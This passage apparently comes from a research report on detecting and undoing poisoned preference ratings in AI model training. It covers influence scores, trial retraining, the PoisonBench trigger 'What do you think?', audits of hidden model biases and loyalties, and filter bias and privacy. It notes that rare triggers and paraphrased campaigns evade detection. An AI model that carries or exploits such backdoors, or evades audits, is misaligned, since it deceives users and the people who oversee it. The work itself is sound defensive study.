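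On the original data, with no artificial flips, reviewers checked the 100 labels scored as most harmful and judged 47 wrong, 38 right and 15 ties. In a random sample of 100, they judged 13 wrong. The scores are useful for choosing which labels people should review first, but automatically deleting the first 100 would have removed more acceptable labels than wrong ones, counting ties as acceptable.

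The method worked with as few as 50 trusted examples, but these had to resemble the training data. With examples from another dataset, the AUROC fell to 0.62. To detect a campaign about a blender, the operator would need trusted examples about blenders, so it would already have to suspect the subject. It could instead measure how much each rating influences how often the assistant recommends the blender, without assuming what the right answer is. That would find the ratings responsible for the recommendations, including those from sincere customers who like the blender.

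Scores for single records can also understate the effect of a group. Once the model agrees with the 100 false labels, removing any one of them changes little, although removing all 100 would reverse the model's answer. The operator should therefore assess clusters or accounts as a whole, and test a large group's effect by retraining the model without it.

*SAFER* (2025) uses the reward model's internal features to find problematic preference pairs. It extracts these features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. This method might identify patterns that aren't visible in individual texts. The paper also argues that filters based on overall statistics can discard unusual but valuable labels.

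### Training a trial model

The operator can measure the effect of a suspect batch of ratings directly by training one model with the batch and another without it, using the same settings. The operator then asks both models the same questions, many times each. If the batch has changed an answer and there is no good reason for the change, the operator leaves the batch out and trains again.

Detecting subtle changes requires a large sample. Suppose a batch raises the frequency of a false claim from 2% to 5%. In 1,000 answers from each model, the operator would expect to see the claim 20 times without the batch and 50 times with it. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about eight. With 100 answers each, the expected counts are two and five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

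Testing 1,000 subjects this thoroughly takes a million answers per model. If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about ten harmless subjects will also look suspicious. The operator can save work by testing only the subjects on which new ratings cluster. If the trial reveals a problem caused by one of 64 batches, the operator can find that batch in six more rounds of training by halving the set of suspect batches each time.

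Some attacks would be obvious in such a trial. When Baumgärtner and colleagues planted praise in the smaller dataset, all six targets eventually appeared favourably in at least 95% of the answers. Counting brand names in the old and new models' answers would have revealed this. A suitable test would also have exposed the poisoned reward model, which on average chose a planted answer over a good ordinary answer 88% of the time, compared with 22% for the clean model.

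Triggered behaviour is much harder to find. *PoisonBench* poisoned 3% to 5% of the data using the trigger "What do you think?", and most models changed by less than 2% when the phrase was absent. Phrases similar to the trigger can sometimes reveal part of the effect. On Llama 3 8B, the exact trigger lowered the helpfulness score by 48 points, and six paraphrases lowered it by 2 to 19 points. Testing variations on common phrases could therefore expose some attacks, but testers could easily miss a trigger such as a rare product name.

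Audits of the finished model have had mixed results. Draganov and colleagues asked models directly about their favourites, and a judge flagged a problem in 100% of tests on models with an ordinary Phantom Transfer bias, but also in 30% of tests on a clean model. The method worked much less well when the bias had a trigger. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, five automated techniques that used only the model's answers detected at most 3.3% of cases in models trained on diluted poison.

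*Split Personality Training* (2026) reports a stronger result for a method that trains an alternate personality into a model to reveal hidden knowledge about its answers. On a model with known biases, the method detected 96.6% of biased answers and passed 95.3% of clean ones. But half of the test answers were biased. If only 0.5% were, the same rates would produce almost ten false alarms for each biased answer found.

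If a bad update has already reached users, the operator can restore the previous release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day. Restoring the model doesn't remove the ratings that caused the problem, so the operator has to quarantine them before the next round of training. The operator should also set aside ratings of the bad model's answers until someone has checked them. The operator can also repair the model with safe examples, but has to know what the model wrongly learned.

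### Taste, politics and privacy

Where a rating has no right answer, an operator can't reliably tell a sincere minority from an attacker by reading the text either, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The operator can use semantic filters only for claims it can check, and rely on random invitations for matters of taste. The invitations would show how many users hold an opinion, but not whether an assistant should adopt it.

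Even the choice of which claims to check reflects someone's views. A judge instructed to remove "misleading political content" would delete different ratings depending on who wrote the instructions and trained the judge. The operator can measure this bias by running the filter on ratings from known honest users with different opinions and comparing the false-positive rates. It could also publish the rules and let outside reviewers examine a sample of the rejected ratings. These measures would make bias easier to find, though they wouldn't make the filter neutral.

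Campaigns will also adapt to the filters. Members can vary their wording, and a language model can easily write hundreds of paraphrases. Clustering feedback by claim instead of wording should catch more of them. A trial update is harder to evade by paraphrasing, because a campaign that wants the assistant to recommend a blender has to change how often the assistant recommends it. The campaign still has an advantage, because the operator may not know which subject it is targeting.

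Privacy rules can prevent an operator from reading conversations or linking them to accounts. Automated checks could run before the operator removes identifiers and pass on only a cluster number and a temporary pseudonym, although even this may need a legal basis. Trial updates partly avoid this problem because staff can test the trained models without reading anyone's conversations. If a batch proves harmful, the operator can exclude all of it unread, but this also discards the honest ratings it contains.
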